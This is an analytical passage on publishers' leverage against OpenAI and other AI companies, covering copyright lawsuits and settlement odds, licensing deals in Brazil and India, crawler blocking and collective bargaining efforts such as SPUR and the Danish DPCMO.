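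A realistic probability may be well under 2%, however. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused to grant a temporary injunction against OpenAI in a case brought by the Indian news agency ANI. It held that an injunction would hurt millions of users and the development of Indian language models (Thyagarajan, *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*). An American judge would apply different law but would also have to weigh the harm to users.

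If OpenAI pays one newspaper group well, others will ask for the same. A confidential settlement would help OpenAI avoid this, but USA TODAY Co. is a listed company, and its investors would notice a payment of $75 million, which would be about as large as its entire "digital other" revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

Companies also settle to avoid a ruling that future plaintiffs could use. Settling with USA TODAY Co. wouldn't do that for OpenAI, because Judge Stein is due to rule on training in the older cases anyway. To avoid the ruling, OpenAI would have to settle with The New York Times and all the other publishers in those cases. Unlike USA TODAY Co., those publishers can therefore seek payment for helping OpenAI avoid it.

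When both sides are confident of winning, there may be no settlement amount they would both accept, even though settling would save them both money. This may be why the main newspaper cases have gone on so long. Court rulings tend to bring the two sides' estimates of their odds closer, so a settlement is more likely after Stein's decision than before it, unless one side is particularly afraid of losing.

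### Folha's settlement

The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo is the clearest example of a publisher that sued OpenAI and then signed with it. In 2025, it sued to make OpenAI stop collecting and using its content without permission or payment. A partnership announced in May 2026 ended the suit, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *OpenAI signs first Brazilian content licensing deals with Folha and UOL*.

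It isn't clear that Folha was paid for what it had sued over. OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show summaries of reporting by Folha and the web portal UOL, with links, and that both companies would get access to OpenAI's software. The announcement doesn't mention the lawsuit, a price or training. Brazilian media critic Christofoletti (2026), in *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?*, describes the agreement as supplying journalism to train AI models. If OpenAI's description is complete, Folha mainly sold the right to retrieve and summarize its articles, and presumably dropped its complaint about past copying as part of the deal.

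OpenAI also had good reasons to want a Brazilian partner whether or not anyone sued. It counts more than 50 million monthly ChatGPT users in Brazil and had no other media partner there. Folha had just signed with Google, so it was evidently willing to license its work to AI companies.

Still, Folha's lawsuit probably made some difference to what OpenAI paid. A Brazilian court would have judged OpenAI's conduct under Brazilian law, which has no direct equivalent of American fair use. Settling with Folha therefore removed a separate legal risk, which settling with one more newspaper suing in Manhattan would not do. But the price and any offer OpenAI made to Folha before the suit aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much the lawsuit added.

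### The two Indian deals

India offers a comparison between a publisher that went to court and one that didn't. ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in 2024. The digital news units of the Indian Express and the Hindustan Times later sought to join the case, Reuters reported. The Times of India stayed out, although a trade association it belongs to took part, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Faces Copyright Lawsuit in India as Media Firms Claim Content Misuse*.

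In September 2026 OpenAI signed deals with the Indian Express Group and with Bennett, Coleman and Co., which publishes the Times of India. The deals are reportedly worth about $3 million and $5 million a year, respectively. The Indian Express's decision to sue may not explain the difference, because the Times of India belongs to a much larger company, which could expect a higher price with or without a lawsuit.

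The timing also counts against the idea that the case forced OpenAI to pay. On 24 July, after 32 hearings, the Delhi court held provisionally that training on ANI's articles was fair dealing, a narrower Indian counterpart of fair use, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. The publishers' legal threat was therefore weaker when OpenAI signed than in the spring. Some threat remained, because the ruling decided only whether to restrain OpenAI for now, and the case continues, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). In mid-September the court again declined to restrain OpenAI immediately, saying it had to hear the company first, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI vs ANI* (2026).

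The Indian Express also had less to offer OpenAI in a settlement than an ordinary plaintiff would. According to CMS, publishers that joined ANI's case could argue only about the law, so OpenAI couldn't end the case by signing a deal with one of them.

Blocking AI crawlers is another possible explanation for the Indian deals. In June 2026 the trade site exchange4media reported that Indian publishers were using crawler blocks as a negotiating tool. But the Times of India had blocked OpenAI's crawler by September 2023, according to exchange4media's *Big Move* (2023), and didn't get a deal for another three years. The Hindustan Times had also blocked the crawler and gone to court, but Foundation, a marketing firm that tracks OpenAI's partnerships, doesn't list it among the publishers that signed in 2026.

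Cases like these can't show that lawsuits cause deals, because nobody can observe what Folha or the Indian Express would have got without suing. Publishers with valuable archives and good lawyers are also more likely both to sue and to win contracts, so suing and signing would often go together even if the lawsuit had no effect. OpenAI was also entering new markets at the time, which gave it a reason to sign local publishers.

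A lawsuit by one publisher may also raise what OpenAI pays others, an effect that comparing individual publishers would miss. The Times of India could benefit from any pressure created by ANI's case without paying a lawyer. News Corp signed its OpenAI contract five months after The New York Times sued. If that lawsuit persuaded OpenAI to pay more to avoid lawsuits from other large publishers, it raised the payment to one of the Times's competitors.

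### Suing some companies and signing with others

The New York Times is suing OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity while licensing its work to Amazon, and CNN has sued Perplexity and signed a deal with Google. The Times's chief executive, Meredith Kopit Levien, said in September 2026 that AI companies using its journalism "have to pay us" and that the Times would enforce its rights (Katz, 2026, *New York Times CEO Warns AI Companies*).

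News Corp has licensed its journalism to OpenAI and Meta. Its subsidiaries Dow Jones and the New York Post are suing Perplexity, and News Corp is suing the maker of the Brave browser.

Besides protecting the prices that existing customers pay, suing one company can bring a publisher new customers, because other companies then have a reason to ask permission before using its work. Amazon may have wanted to avoid a lawsuit when it agreed to pay the Times, although neither company has said so. Or it may simply have wanted recipes and news for Alexa.

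Suing is expensive. The Times spent $3.8 million on litigation over generative AI in the third quarter of 2026, up from earlier spending, according to a report by 久遠 (2026) on the Japanese site Media Innovation, *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増*. At that pace, it would spend about $15 million a year. It has already spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies, and its case against OpenAI has yet to reach trial. The $15 million in the model is therefore probably too low for a publisher leading a case, but it may be reasonable for USA TODAY Co., which isn't leading one.

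The Times can easily afford the $3.8 million it spent on the litigation in the quarter. Its revenue was $768.5 million and its net income was $97.4 million (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*), so the litigation cost about half a percent of revenue. Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year, which would more than cover the cost. The same $3.8 million would have used up most of USA TODAY Co.'s $4.3 million in free cash flow for that quarter.

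Most publishers on OpenAI's list of partners signed without suing it. Tobitt (2026) reports in *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* that OpenAI has around 20 licensing deals with publishers and a similar number of active lawsuits. If OpenAI routinely paid to settle lawsuits, more of the publishers that sued it should have deals by now. But OpenAI may be waiting for the fair-use ruling, in which case that number could grow quickly if the publishers win.

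### Does another plaintiff add pressure?

Many other publishers had already sued OpenAI when USA TODAY Co. filed its lawsuit in October 2026. *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* (Bryant, 2026) reports that the owners of nearly 400 local newspapers sued both companies in the same New York court in June. The how-to website wikiHow and the Argentine publisher Editorial Perfil sued OpenAI in August, and The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 4 September.

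Small publishers benefit from suing together mainly because they can share the cost. Tobitt counts more than 30 owners behind the local newspapers' suit. If 30 of them split a $15 million legal bill, each pays $500,000. An owner with a 30% chance of winning $5 million can expect $1.5 million, so suing makes sense at that price, but it would not if the owner had to pay the whole bill. OpenAI also has to take the group seriously, though it could have ignored each newspaper on its own.

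A publisher the size of The Seattle Times can perhaps sue with just one partner. Even so, its president and chief executive, Alan Fisco, told employees that suing "was not an easy decision", according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Seattle Times and Newsday join publisher AI lawsuits against OpenAI, Microsoft*. Microsoft said that the suit had surprised it and that it was "always happy to sit down and explore solutions", which could be an opening for a deal or just a standard press statement.

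New plaintiffs do much less to change the odds of winning. The consolidated cases all depend heavily on Stein's view of training, and the court has paused USA TODAY Co.'s case until he rules on the older ones. The company can't add its evidence about shrinking local newspapers to the motions he is considering.

But a place in the queue can be valuable. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Stein rules for the publishers. If he does, USA TODAY Co.'s chance of winning its $250 million rises to 66%, and if he doesn't, it falls to 6%. That makes its chance today 30%, as in the original example.

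The settlement range would be $150 million to $180 million after a ruling for the publishers, and zero to $30 million after a ruling for OpenAI. If USA TODAY Co. had waited for the ruling before suing, it would probably have lost more of its claims to the three-year limitation period. The same deadline may explain why so many newspapers sued in 2026, though most haven't given their reasons.

More plaintiffs also increase the most OpenAI could lose. For example, if 20 publishers each had a 30% chance of winning $250 million and their cases were unrelated, OpenAI would probably lose about six of them and pay roughly $1.5 billion. If all 20 cases depended on one ruling, OpenAI would have a 70% chance of paying nothing and a 30% chance of paying $5 billion. The average is $1.5 billion either way, but a company that needs to reassure investors may pay extra to avoid the risk of a $5 billion loss.

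OpenAI can't easily settle with all the newspapers at once, however, because they have filed separate lawsuits. Anthropic could settle with a large group of authors and publishers together because they had sued as a class. OpenAI would have to negotiate with many of the newspapers, and each would want at least what the last one got. So additional plaintiffs give OpenAI more reason to want a general settlement but less reason to settle with any one of them.

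### What weakens publishers

OpenAI can often replace one newspaper's reporting with another's. Suppose an AI company would pay up to $10 million a year to be able to answer questions about national politics, and ten newspapers cover the subject about equally well. A single newspaper that refuses to sell has almost no leverage, because the company can use the other nine and lose almost nothing. If all ten refuse, the company loses the full $10 million in value. Newspapers together can therefore be worth far more to a buyer than any one of them can charge alone.

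This problem affects USA TODAY's national coverage more than its local papers. But few people ask about any one local story, so OpenAI may decide to accept an occasional bad answer.

There are also few buyers, so a publisher that falls out with OpenAI has little choice of where else to license its archive. David Buttle, a consultant who used to work for the Financial Times, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, that publishers are fragmented while the other side is "a handful of players with endless resources".

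OpenAI has also been selective. Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive who advises Mediahuis, told the institute that OpenAI seems to sign one licensing deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. If OpenAI wants only one partner, publishers have to compete to be chosen, which lowers the price, and the rest get nothing. The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since OpenAI signed two groups in India and has many partners in the United States. American publishers are held back more by OpenAI's existing contracts with the Associated Press, News Corp and The Washington Post, which reduce its need for another supplier of national news.

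All this mainly weakens publishers when they sell new articles for retrieval. Past training is different because OpenAI can't choose a substitute for articles it has already copied, and each publisher has its own legal claim, however many similar newspapers there are. But publishers can no longer threaten to withhold those articles, so a lawsuit is close to the only leverage they have over such copying. Karen Rønde, who runs the Danish publishers' collective bargaining organisation, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI doesn't dispute having trained on Danish articles "but they will not pay for it".

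### Blocking crawlers

Blocking AI crawlers lets a publisher threaten to withhold future articles. By the end of 2023, 79% of the most widely used American news sites were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to the Reuters Institute's *How many news websites block AI crawlers*. OpenAI has only around 20 publisher deals worldwide, so blocking doesn't lead to a contract in most cases.

One reason is that a company may be able to get blocked articles from someone else who has scraped them. Tobitt reports that a judge found it plausible that Perplexity had conspired with data-scraping firms to get around Reddit's access controls, and let Reddit's case continue. Lawsuits like Reddit's, and News Corp's against Brave, support blocking because a publisher can charge more for access if courts punish those who get in without paying.

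Blocking scrapers may soon become simpler. According to CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026), large AI companies promised in October 2026 to honour a single standard instruction against some kinds of scraping, so publishers would no longer need a separate command for each bot. This would help small newspapers without technical staff. Smaller scrapers that have made no such promise could still ignore the instruction.

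A site can charge a lot for access to material that is hard to replace. In 2024, Reddit made a $60 million-a-year deal that let Google train models on its users' posts, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Was a Lifeline for Publishers* (2026). Reddit didn't have to sue Google first. Few newspapers have anything comparable to Reddit's vast collection of user discussions, which no wire service can replace.

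### Marketplaces and collective bargaining

A marketplace lets small publishers sell content without negotiating their own contracts, and an AI company can buy from hundreds of them through one system. Microsoft and Amazon have tried this approach. The start-up ProRata builds an AI search box for publishers' websites and shares half of the advertising revenue among the publishers whose articles contributed to an answer. It has agreements covering almost 1,500 publications, according to the Reuters Institute.

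Marketplaces remove the cost of making thousands of small contracts, but they don't much improve a publisher's options if it refuses a deal. An AI company can still buy from the cheapest seller or buy nothing. Marketplace payments also tend to be for retrieval, so they are unlikely to establish a price for past training.

The RSL Collective comes closer to real collective bargaining. It has about 1,500 media members, including USA TODAY, the Associated Press and The Guardian, and plans to offer AI companies one licence, at one price, for all their content. When the Reuters Institute described the plan, it wasn't active yet, and members could opt out of a licence with any particular AI company. The opt-out may be necessary to attract large publishers, but it also lets an AI company offer the most valuable members better deals individually.

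The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026 to agree on common technical standards and a licensing framework. The New York Times and more than 40 others, including The Atlantic and The Economist, joined in October. SPUR doesn't bargain over prices, and its members remain free to make their own deals.

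SPUR could still help its members get slightly better prices. If publishers all define training and retrieval the same way, they can more easily compare offers and refuse a contract that vaguely allows both uses. But SPUR can't stop an AI company from replacing one member with another. Its members also want different things. The Financial Times, The Guardian and The Atlantic already have contracts with OpenAI and could lose income in a confrontation, while The New York Times is suing OpenAI.

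Danish publishers have gone much further and negotiate together through DPCMO, which represents almost the whole national news industry, including the public broadcaster. OpenAI therefore can't sign the largest Danish newspaper and ignore the others. Yet no Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI when the Reuters Institute described the effort. Denmark is a small market, and OpenAI could apparently do without licensed Danish news. Rønde said the publishers would prefer commercial deals and had tried mediation and arbitration, which many of the technology companies declined. In February 2026 the publishers announced that they were suing OpenAI.
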